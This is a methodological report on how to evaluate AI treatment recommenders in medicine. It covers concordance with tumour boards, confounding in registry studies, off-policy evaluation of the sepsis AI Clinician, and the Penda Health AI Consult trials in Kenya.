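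*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared both the model and the board with a third standard. A surgical oncologist worked out what German guidelines recommended for 30 patients after surgery. GPT-5.4, which had access to the guideline documents, and the tumour board each fully agreed with this standard in 21 cases. Both fully agreed with it in 17 cases, only the model did in four, only the board did in another four, and neither did in five.

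The model would have scored 25 out of 30 if the researchers had accepted differences in detail, such as how long to give a drug. The sample is so small that a score of 21 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 85%. Even so, the equal scores illustrate that a tumour board's decision is one of several defensible answers. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a blinded study in Hyderabad in which ChatGPT partly agreed with the board in about 35 of 106 cases. ChatGPT's answer was preferred in about 21 of these and the board's in about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

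### Two models with 90 matches each

Suppose there are two treatments. For each patient one of them is better and gives a 60% chance of responding, while the other gives 40%. A panel picks the better one for 80 of 100 patients. If everyone gets what the panel recommends, 56 patients can be expected to respond (80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4). Here is what happens if they follow a model's recommendations instead:

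| Model | Matches with the panel | Patients given the better treatment | Expected responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel exactly | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| Departs from the panel in 10 cases, all of which the panel got wrong | 90 | 90 | 58 |
| Departs from the panel in 10 cases, all of which the panel got right | 90 | 70 | 54 |
| Corrects all 20 of the panel's mistakes | 80 | 100 | 60 |

The two models in the middle have the same concordance, but one gains two responders per hundred patients and the other loses two. The model with the lowest concordance is the best of the four, but a team that ranked them by concordance would choose the one that changes nothing.

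High concordance limits how much a model can change outcomes. If it departs from the panel in 10 cases out of 100, and no choice shifts a patient's chance of responding by more than 20 percentage points, following it changes the expected number of responders by at most two. But the limit depends on the size of the worst mistake, and a single recommendation of a drug that causes fatal bleeding could outweigh many small improvements. The calculation also assumes that the panel would otherwise have made the decision. In a clinic without specialists, the gain could be larger, or the model could do harm if the panel's preferred treatments need equipment or follow-up that the clinic doesn't have.

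Real panels do make choices that their colleagues reject. Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, paired Watson's recommendations with the treatments that doctors at a Bangkok hospital had actually given. In 166 of 313 pairs the two were identical. For the other 147, senior oncologists at the hospital judged both treatments without knowing which was Watson's:

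| Judgement on the 147 pairs that differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and roughly equal | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's preferred | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctors' preferred | 14 |
| Only the doctors' choice acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's choice acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Of the 147 disagreements, the oncologists found both treatments acceptable in 53 and rejected their own colleagues' treatment in 47. They rejected Watson's recommendation more often, in 75 cases. An ordinary concordance study would have counted all 147 as Watson's errors.

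This design is much more informative than counting matches, and it takes only some of the oncologists' time. But "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practice, so a better treatment from elsewhere could be judged unacceptable. The oncologists also did not review the 166 identical pairs, so they would have missed any mistake there that Watson shared with the doctors. In one of the pairs they did review, for a patient with rectal cancer, they found both treatments out of date.

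### Testing a model on its teachers

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the clinicians on the panel also supplied the training labels. Suppose the three psychiatrists who labelled cases for the antidepressant team wrongly believe that mirtazapine suits everyone who sleeps badly. The model learns the same mistake. When the team tests it on new patients, the same psychiatrists again choose mirtazapine for the poor sleepers, so the model's mistakes count as matches. A model that avoided the mistake would score lower.

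Testing on new patients can show that the model has learned the psychiatrists' preferences and hasn't merely memorised the training cases, but it doesn't test the preferences themselves. Successful training should produce a high score in such a test. A low score is more informative, because it means the model can't reproduce even the judgements it was trained on. Hagen reports two earlier studies that compared Watson with oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital that trained it. One found high agreement, at 90%, and the other low agreement, at 50%.

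A test of agreement can be circular even when the clinicians in it did not write the labels. In *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, three American breast-cancer experts chose treatments without seeing Watson's advice. One of them had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering five years earlier. Her choices were among Watson's "recommended" treatments 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if doctors keep a hospital's habits after they leave.

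Language models raise the same problem in another form. Krollmann and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the guidelines and then scored its answers against them. This fairly tests whether the model can apply a guideline to a patient, but it adds no evidence that the guideline is right.

The antidepressant team should therefore recruit a second panel of psychiatrists who trained and work elsewhere, and report the model's agreement with both panels. If the model agrees with the first panel, whose judgements it was trained on, in 90% of cases and with the second in 70%, while the two panels agree with each other in 85%, it has probably learned or exaggerated peculiarities of the first panel. If all three figures are close to 90%, the model has learned judgements that psychiatrists widely share, though those judgements could still be wrong.

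### Reading the disagreements

The most useful results of a concordance study are the individual cases in which the model and the panel disagree. Some will be gross errors, such as Watson's recommendation of bevacizumab for a man who was bleeding. Anyone reviewing the disagreements would have spotted that error at once, but one such case among several hundred would not have noticeably changed the overall percentage.

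Other disagreements occur because the system lacks an input. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2018), in *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*, found that Watson agreed with actual practice for only 23.2% of a group of breast-cancer patients when it lacked the result of a tumour gene-activity test. It couldn't identify the patients who didn't need chemotherapy. With the test result, it identified 80% of them and still recommended chemotherapy for everyone who needed it, judged by actual practice. More training without the test result would probably not have helped.

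Disagreements also tend to cluster, which makes them quicker to review. Seven of the 88 cases that the American breast-cancer experts saw produced 59% of their disagreements with Watson. In the study by Jo and colleagues, all four models differed from the board on 17 of the 107 patients. None of these 17 had a tumour that clearly could not be removed. Such disagreements were more common when the cancer was in the pancreas, when it had returned or was already under treatment, and when the board was unsure, although the board was very unsure in only seven cases.

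The antidepressant team could give each disputed case to a psychiatrist who doesn't know which drug the model chose. She would record whether the summary left out something important, whether one of the drugs was unsafe, and how much difference she expected the choice to make. If she thinks the two drugs are within a point of each other, the dispute needs no further work. As in the audit of the training labels, the team should mix in some undisputed cases without telling her which they are.

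## Testing against recorded patient outcomes

When a model and a panel of doctors recommend different treatments, medical records can show how earlier patients fared on each one. Using records is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But the factors that lead doctors to choose a treatment, such as how ill the patient is, often affect the outcome too, and most of the work in this kind of test is separating their effect from the treatment's.

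### One rule at a time

A single rule is easier to check than a whole recommendation. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at one Boston hospital to predict who would die there. The program produced 126 short rules, each picking out a group of patients by a few facts, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Fifteen clinicians then spent an average of 41 minutes each judging whether each group's risk of death was higher or lower than average, without seeing the actual death rates.

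The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the observed death rates, then looked at the rules whose two ranks differed most. Overall, patients in the groups that clinicians rated as riskier did die more often. Some of the exceptions were probably the clinicians' mistakes. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea or bilirubin in the blood.

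Other exceptions exposed faults in the data. Clinicians expected patients with the lowest coma scores to be at very high risk, but the records showed only a moderate risk. The database gave the lowest possible score to patients with a breathing tube, whose responses staff can't test. Of 1,236 patients without a tube who scored below 8, 28% died, compared with 19% of the 6,493 patients with a tube.

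A measure of oxygen in the blood had a similar problem. It was missing for 54% of patients, mostly people without a tube, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. A high value therefore partly indicated that the patient had a tube. Clinicians considered high values reassuring, and they were right about patients without a tube. Among patients with high values, 4.6% of those without a tube died, compared with 13% of those with one.

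Dropping the rules on which the clinicians and the data disagreed most made the program less accurate on patients from the same dataset, but more accurate on later patients and on the same patients after the database's managers had recoded their records. Dropping all but the 53 rules with the closest agreement lowered accuracy again.

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, repeated the exercise with 25 clinicians and 46 rules about when to take children off a ventilator. Removing the three most disputed rules raised the area under the curve at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, a gain they consider too small to matter clinically. They also suspect the clinicians misunderstood the most disputed rule. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check both the expert's judgement and the data.

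This method can test predictors but not effect modifiers. For example, the antidepressant team could use it to check whether people who sleep badly recover less often, but not whether they do better on mirtazapine than on sertraline.

### Survival when ChatGPT and the doctors agreed

*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested three models' treatment recommendations for 13,614 patients from a Korean national registry whose liver cancer was diagnosed between 2008 and 2020. ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 each received the registry's facts about each patient, along with the treatment guidelines in force at the time, and recommended a treatment. Two liver specialists decided whether each recommendation matched the treatment the patient had received. ChatGPT matched in 31.1% of cases, Gemini in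 32.7% and Claude in 26.8%.

The researchers then compared the survival of matched and mismatched patients using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that matched patients died at a rate 20% lower than mismatched ones, and a ratio above 1 means that they died at a higher rate. These are the results for ChatGPT:

| Stage of cancer | Patients | Unadjusted | Adjusted for recorded differences | Weighted |
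|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4,064 | 0.626 | 0.743 | 0.847 |
| Intermediate | 5,265 | 1.091 | 1.008 | not given |
| Advanced | 4,285 | 2.271 | 1.650 | 1.513 |

Gemini and Claude showed the same pattern, with adjusted ratios of 0.902 and 0.849 in early disease and 1.586 and 1.483 in advanced disease. Nobody in the study was treated on a model's advice, and the ratios don't measure what would have happened if they had been. They therefore don't show that doctors should follow ChatGPT when the cancer is early and ignore it when the cancer is advanced.

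In early disease, ChatGPT's recommendation did not match the doctors' treatment for 2,923 patients. For 1,682 of them, ChatGPT recommended surgery, but the doctors had destroyed the tumour with heat or blocked its blood supply. The mismatched patients were older and had weaker livers, so many of them were probably unfit for surgery. Patients fit enough for an operation tend to live longer whatever treatment they get.

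In advanced disease, ChatGPT tended to recommend either a drug such as sorafenib or comfort care alone, while doctors often treated the tumour directly if the liver still worked well. As a result, the cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62.4% of matched patients but only 23.7% of mismatched ones. If ChatGPT and the doctor both chose comfort care for a dying patient, the case counted as a match, and the patient's death soon afterwards was not evidence against ChatGPT.

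This is confounding by indication. Adjusting for the recorded differences between the patients moved both ratios towards 1, as expected if such differences explained much of the result. The registry did not record some things the doctors knew, such as the tumour's exact location or what the patient wanted, so Yang and colleagues could not adjust for them. They say the study can't establish cause and effect.

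Following ChatGPT changes a patient's treatment only when it disagrees with the doctor, so any benefit or harm must come from the 69% of patients whose treatment did not match its recommendation. Even with better records, the study could only compare these patients with other people, not with how they themselves would have done on the treatment ChatGPT recommended.

The same design can also overstate the benefit of human advice. Kandemir, Roeper and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations and Its Association with Survival*, compared 406 bowel-cancer patients who received everything their tumour board recommended with 52 who did not. Median survival was 78 months in the first group and 65 in the second. But a third of the first group had stage I cancer, the least advanced, compared with three of the other 52. Some patients missed the recommended treatment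 because their disease progressed quickly, and 16 refused chemotherapy. The survival difference persisted after adjustment for stage, age and general fitness. The board's advice may well have helped, but people who refuse chemotherapy probably differ from those who accept it in ways that hospital records don't capture.

### How weighting works

A constructed example shows how badly crude comparisons can mislead. Doctors treat 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients, and prefer treatment B for the severe cases:

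| | Given A | Recovered on A | Given B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Severe | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 48 (48%) |

B is better by 10 points for both kinds of patient, but A appears better by 14 points overall because most of the patients who got A were only mildly ill. If a model recommended A for everybody, its matched patients (those who got A) would recover 62% of the time and its mismatched patients (those who got B) 48% of the time. The design used in the liver-cancer study would therefore make the model look beneficial, even though it always recommends the worse treatment.

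Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each patient 1/*p* times, where *p* is the probability that a patient of that kind would get the treatment they got. A mildly ill patient had an 80% chance of getting A, so each one who did counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. A severely ill patient had only a 20% chance of getting A, so each one who did counts as five. The 100 patients on A now stand for 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and the estimated recovery rate if everybody got A is

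(56 × 1.25 + 6 × 5) / 200 = 50%

The same calculation for B gives (16 × 5 + 32 × 1.25) / 200 = 60%, which is the right answer.

If nobody recorded severity, the calculation can't correct for it. Half of all patients got each treatment, so every patient counts twice and the result is again 62% for A and 48% for B. Nothing in the calculation reveals the error.

Weighting may also fail when severity is recorded imperfectly. Suppose the records classify 80% of the mild cases and 80% of the severe cases correctly, whichever treatment the patients got. Weighting by recorded severity then gives about 59% for A and 51% for B, so the worse treatment still looks better, even though the two groups are perfectly balanced on recorded severity. Yang and colleagues report that weighting balanced all their recorded variables, which is necessary but doesn't show how well those variables captured how ill the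 patients were.

Weighting also needs some patients of every kind to have received each treatment. If none of the 100 mild patients had received B, there would have been no outcomes for mild patients on B to weight. If only one had, that patient would have counted as 100, and the estimate would have depended heavily on whether they recovered.

### Imitating a trial

Target-trial emulation, which Hernán and Robins developed, is meant to prevent errors that come from how a team sets up the comparison. The team writes a protocol for the randomised trial it would have liked to run, then follows it as closely as the records allow.

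The antidepressant team's written definition already contains most of a protocol. The team would select patients using what their doctors knew on the day of the first prescription, and count the 12 weeks from that day. It would run the model on the same facts and compare two strategies, "start the drug the model recommends" and "start whatever the doctor prefers". It would weight patients by every recorded reason for the choice of drug, in place of randomisation.

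The choice of starting day can bias the comparison. Suppose the team counted people as mirtazapine patients only if they had collected the drug for three months. Anyone who felt worse and stopped after two weeks would be left out of that group, and mirtazapine would look better than it is. The same bias arises in cancer studies when the surgical group excludes patients who died while waiting for an operation. Everyone in that group survived long enough to have surgery, which makes surgery look more effective than it is.

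Yang and colleagues counted follow-up from the start of treatment. To check for immortal-time bias, they repeated the analysis using only patients who had survived for a year. The pattern stayed the same, but the second analysis leaves out everyone who died in the first year, when a bad treatment choice could do much of its harm.

A careful emulation gets rid of errors like these. It can't replace a reason for treatment that nobody wrote down.

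### Doubly robust estimates

A team can also predict outcomes instead of weighting patients. It trains a model of how likely each kind of patient is to recover on each treatment, then averages the predictions for the treatments that its recommender would choose. A doubly robust estimate combines this with weighting:

estimate = average of [ *m* + *w* × (*y* − *m*) ]

Here *m* is the predicted chance of recovery on the recommended treatment, and *y* is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is 1/*p* for patients who received the recommended treatment and zero for everyone else. The second term uses the patients who received the recommended treatment to correct errors in the prediction.

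In the example above, suppose the recommender always chooses B and the model predicts a 50% chance of recovery for every patient. Among those who got B, 16 mild patients recovered where the model predicted 10, and 32 severe patients recovered where it predicted 40. With the right weights, the correction is (6 × 5 − 8 × 1.25) / 200, or 10 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 50% to the true 60%. If the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, the prediction errors cancel within each group, so the estimate is still 60%. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 50% and a weight of two for everyone, the estimate is 48%.

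So the method can give the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. But if severity is missing from the records, both will be wrong. Yang and colleagues' doubly robust estimates for ChatGPT were hazard ratios of 0.789 in early disease and 1.571 in advanced disease. These are close to the other adjusted figures, as expected when every method uses the same incomplete registry.

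### The AI Clinician

Off-policy evaluation extends these methods to treatments that doctors adjust repeatedly. The best-known medical example is the treatment of sepsis. Patients often need intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors vary widely in how much of each they give. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learned doses from 17,083 intensive-care admissions.

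The program sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and chose one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which searches for the choices that lead to the highest reward. The reward was 100 points if a patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died. On records of 79,073 other admissions at 128 hospitals, the researchers estimated the average reward at 84.5 for the program's choices and 56.9 for the doctors'. Taken literally, a score of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would have died, when 16.4% actually died in hospital. It would be astonishing if changing the doses of two familiar treatments cut deaths by more than half.

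The estimate came from a form of weighting. For a sequence of decisions, a patient's weight is a product with one factor for each step:

*w* = product over all steps of (probability that the program gives this dose / probability that doctors give this dose)

If the program recommends exactly one dose at each step, a patient's record gets zero weight if the doctor gives a different dose even once. If doctors give the recommended dose half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 will have received it at all 13 steps.

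Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how serious this is for sepsis. Three of the co-authors had helped make the AI Clinician. The team trained a similar program on sepsis records and tested it on 3,855 patients, of whom on average only 25 had weights above zero. Those 25 were not typical, as they stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients in general.

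In the same study, one estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above the doctors' own decisions. The only patients who counted towards that policy's score were those who had received neither treatment, and they were mostly less ill already. A doubly robust estimator gave steadier results and favoured the learned program, but it relied on a model that, used alone, implied nobody would die in a group where 21% had died. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* adds that doubly robust methods also depend on how many patients still count after weighting.

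The AI Clinician paper's second piece of evidence was that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given roughly the doses the program recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own program, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were so small that the patients whose doses came close to them were largely those who had been given very little.

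### The dispute over the zero-drug result

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a similar anomaly in the AI Clinician's published results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most runs. They argued that when a patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but hardly affects the program's score if the program would have done something different. They also built their own version and showed that it kept recommending no treatment for a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours.

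The AI Clinician's makers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They explained that the zero-drug score is high because the method calculates it from only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also objected that Jeter's group had used far fewer patients and a different model, and that one patient proves little.

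The last two objections are fair. But explaining the zero-drug score this way means conceding the main point, that the method can give a policy a high score because of which patients it counts. The program recommends more vasopressor, which rules out one version of this problem but not others. According to the reply, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended doses in 513 of the 750 states. So the recommendations weren't bizarre, but if only one patient in 20 gets the recommended dose at each step, almost nobody gets it for a whole stay. Both sides agreed that the program was not ready for patients, and Komorowski and colleagues called for prospective tests.

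### What the newer programs changed

Later work uses better learning methods but has not solved the problem of evaluation. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its program agrees with doctors, alongside measures of quality and safety, because its makers could not test it on live patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) tests its treatments on simulated patients as well as by weighting data from real ones. It acknowledges that weighting is unstable when the program and the doctors differ a lot, and that the simulation is only as good as the model behind it. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, warns that an inaccurate simulator can amplify bias. For example, a simulator trained on records in which the sickest patients received vasopressors may wrongly show the drugs causing deaths.

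*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls evaluation the main barrier to using such programs. It describes how, when the training records include patients in palliative care, a program can learn harmful habits that ordinary error measures don't detect. Researchers are now also using language models to recommend treatment, as in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026).

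The most useful recent test concerns stroke. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained programs to choose drugs that prevent blood clots, using data on 44,894 patients from a Korean registry. Weighting was unworkable because the effective sample was only 0.21% of the patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict patients' reward under the new policy.

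When the outcome was disability after one year, the program appeared to outperform the doctors by 0.0133, on a scale where one grade of disability equals 0.167. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from facts known before treatment and subtracted that prediction from the outcome. After this adjustment, the program's apparent advantage disappeared (−0.0004).

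In theory, that subtraction should not have affected the difference between two policies for the same patients, because it changes a patient's score by the same amount whichever treatment they get. The advantage's disappearance suggests that the original estimate reflected differences in patients' initial condition rather than an effect of treatment.

Rhee found a similar drop with disability at three months, from 0.0101 to 0.0025. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment as well, because the adjusted version also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. The original three-month estimate had passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders. The adjustment might also remove some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's estimate, but the remaining advantage would still be tiny. Any team that reports a gain from off-policy evaluation should test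 it with the same adjustment, which would take an afternoon or two.

### Using trials that have already finished

Data from old randomised trials avoid most of these problems. Treatment was assigned at random, so how ill patients were did not influence which treatment they got, and the probability used in the weights is known exactly. If a new model recommends one of the two treatments for each patient, about half the patients in an evenly split trial will have received the recommended treatment by chance.

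In 2014, Robert DeRubeis and colleagues used data from a trial comparing antidepressant medication with cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of psychotherapy. Of the 154 patients they analysed, 104 had received medication and 50 therapy. They used five traits, including marital status, employment and earlier drug treatment, to predict how depressed each patient would be after each treatment. They made each patient's predictions with a model fitted to the other 153 patients.

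For 60% of the patients, the model predicted a difference between the two treatments of at least three points on a standard depression scale. Among them, those who happened to receive the treatment predicted to suit them ended up less depressed than the others, by 0.58 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 1.01). That is a large effect for depression, but the interval is wide. The researchers had also used all the patients to pick the five traits, which tends to make such results look better than they would be in new patients.

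A comparison between lucky and unlucky patients also exaggerates what a recommender would add, because without it nobody would deliberately give every patient the wrong treatment. Suppose the antidepressant team finds a trial in which 400 patients received sertraline or mirtazapine at random:

| | Share of patients | Recovered on sertraline | Recovered on mirtazapine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends mirtazapine | 30% | 40% | 50% |
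| Model recommends sertraline | 70% | 45% | 40% |

If every patient got the drug the model recommends, 46.5% would recover, compared with 40% if every patient got the other drug, a difference of 6.5 points. But if doctors gave everyone sertraline, 43.5% would recover, so the model's advantage over that policy is only three points. That advantage comes entirely from the 120 patients for whom the model recommends mirtazapine. With only 60 of them on each drug, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference in that group runs from about −8 to +28, so the trial can't show whether the model helps. Pooling several trials would narrow the interval.

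The model's training data must not include the trial used to test it. This is hard to guarantee for a language model, whose training data may include the published results. A trial also can't test recommendations for drugs it didn't include or for the kinds of patients it excluded. Because nobody in the trial saw the model's advice, finding out how doctors would respond to it requires a new trial.

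### Calibration and other hospitals

A recommender that displays a chance of recovery should also be well calibrated, but records can test this only for the treatments patients received. The AI Clinician's developers simulated 2.5 million courses of illness under the doctors' usual treatment and got a death rate of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This shows good calibration for the doctors' doses, but the simulation could be badly wrong about the doses the program recommended, which far fewer patients had received.

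If a model is used to choose between treatments, the difference it predicts between their outcomes must also be calibrated. To check this, the antidepressant team could take the trial patients for whom its model predicts a 10-point advantage for mirtazapine and see whether recovery in the two arms differs by about 10 points.

External validation means repeating the tests on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. It detects models that depend on one hospital's habits or record-keeping, like the program that had learned from miscoded coma scores. But the AI Clinician's high score also came from an external test, which covered 128 hospitals. Doctors in most hospitals give more vasopressor to sicker patients, so a method that doesn't separate the effects of illness from those of treatment can produce the same error in all of them.

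## Testing in prospective trials

In a prospective trial, doctors see a recommender's advice while they are still deciding on treatment, and researchers then follow the patients. Teams usually first run the model without showing clinicians its advice, then let a few clinicians use it under close supervision, and then run a randomised trial to compare care with and without the model.

The best-documented example is AI Consult, a tool used by Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of training and treat nearly all conditions. AI Consult sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, which comments on them during the visit.

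### Silent running and supervised use

In silent running, the model receives live data and its advice is logged but not shown to clinicians. The team learns whether the inputs arrive complete and on time, how often the model would raise an alarm, and how often its advice differs from the doctor's decision.

When a treatment recommender runs silently, its advice can't influence care, but this raises an ethical problem because clinicians don't see its warnings. In one study, Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians who had no access to it. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) that one of those clinicians' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The tool had logged several serious alerts about examining the heart and lungs more closely. A team should decide in advance who reads the silent alerts,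 how soon, and when that person may step in.

Supervised use exposes real patients to the advice, so its effects need checking. The first version of AI Consult answered only when an officer pressed a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of its answers from 2024. The physicians judged that 99% of the answers followed local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful advice. In 67 of those cases, some of that advice ended up in the officer's final notes. In 118 visits, the tool reduced or removed a risk in the officer's first draft. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

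The second version checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers have to acknowledge a red one before continuing. Penda allowed a month for officers to get used to it, which exposed problems that earlier testing had missed. Replies slowed when many officers used the tool at once, so engineers rebuilt it to answer in under three seconds on average. Officers also ignored many alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. After Penda coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues, the figure fell to 20% for those with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest. A trial during the first month would have tested a slow tool that officers often ignored.

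### Choices in the design

Most trials compare a tool with usual care. This shows whether a hospital should adopt the tool, but not which part of it helped. In the Leeds abdominal-pain study, more than half the improvement in first diagnoses came with a paper form, before the computer added anything. The antidepressant team could isolate the effect of the personalised ranking by giving doctors in the control group the same questionnaire and screens, with standard guideline advice in place of the ranking. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression Medication Enhancement* (2025), a trial of another antidepressant recommender, partly did this by giving patients in both groups the same online portal for questionnaires. Testing whether expert labels are a good basis for training would require a control group that uses a matched model trained on outcomes.

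The team also has to decide whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients needs the fewest people, but each doctor then treats patients in both groups and may apply what she learns from the tool to all of them. Penda's officers seemed to learn from the tool. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study, while it stayed at 45–50% for officers without access. Randomising clinicians puts all of a doctor's patients in the same group, but colleagues can still pass on tips. One officer told Korom's team that the better notes had had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Randomising clinics would largely prevent that, but it requires many clinics.

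Expert ratings are a convenient endpoint because they are available within weeks and for almost every visit. But when a model was trained on expert labels, the raters may share the labellers' mistakes, which is also a weakness of concordance studies. Patient outcomes avoid this problem but are often rare or slow to appear. The team should choose its endpoint before the trial starts.

Doctors can't be blinded to advice they are reading, but patients sometimes can be, and the people who assess outcomes nearly always can. Blinding matters more when the outcome is mood or the decision to stop taking a drug than when it is death, because a patient who believes a computer chose the ideal drug for her may report feeling better and keep taking it for longer.

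### AI Consult in 2025: fewer errors in the notes

For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave about half the officers in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main period, which began after the first month, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the group with the tool (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

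Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet when Penda called patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't respond. Most of the errors evidently made no difference that patients had noticed by then.

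The ratings were also unreliable, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only a little better than chance on whether it contained a treatment error (κ = 0.22). Random disagreement like this tends to hide differences between groups, so it doesn't explain the result, but it makes the number of errors hard to interpret.

The patients' reports were also flawed. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. A trial that used visits to other clinics as its endpoint could therefore have made inappropriate prescribing look beneficial.

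The coaching seems to have mattered as much as the software. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction in treatment errors was 4%, which is compatible with no effect. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. In the main period, the reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the notes and about 22% when OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 graded them. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be because a language model had already influenced the notes.

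### AI Consult in 2026: better ratings, similar outcomes

The randomised trial was designed to test whether patients benefited. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and included 9,347 in the main analysis. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who telephoned them after 3 and 14 days knew which group the patients were in.

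The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and death, as well as missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions. Two family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the patient's group, so even this endpoint depended partly on expert opinion.

| | With the tool | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
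|---|---|---|---|
| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate (2,000 visits) | not given | not given | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 42% | 46% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment started for newly diagnosed high blood pressure | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

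The experts clearly preferred the plans written with the tool, but the trial found no clear improvement in treatment failures or in the prescribing decisions it measured. The last three rows are based on few events or few patients, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the notes that the experts later rated, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the experts did not know which visits had used AI. Blinding the experts prevents deliberate favouritism, but it can't correct for a note that describes better care than the patient received.

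Better treatment may also make little difference over 14 days, because many illnesses seen in primary care clear up anyway. And officers often did not act on the advice. The experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 195 in full and another 573 in part. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

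The Penda trial is evidence that expert ratings are a weak endpoint, since the ratings improved substantially without a detectable change in outcomes. It did not test whether training on expert labels produces a good recommender, because Penda gave a general language model written instructions, including summaries of guidelines, and did not train a model on clinicians' treatment choices. Current language models are much better than GPT-4o, which the trial used, and might get better results, but expert ratings would still be a weak endpoint.

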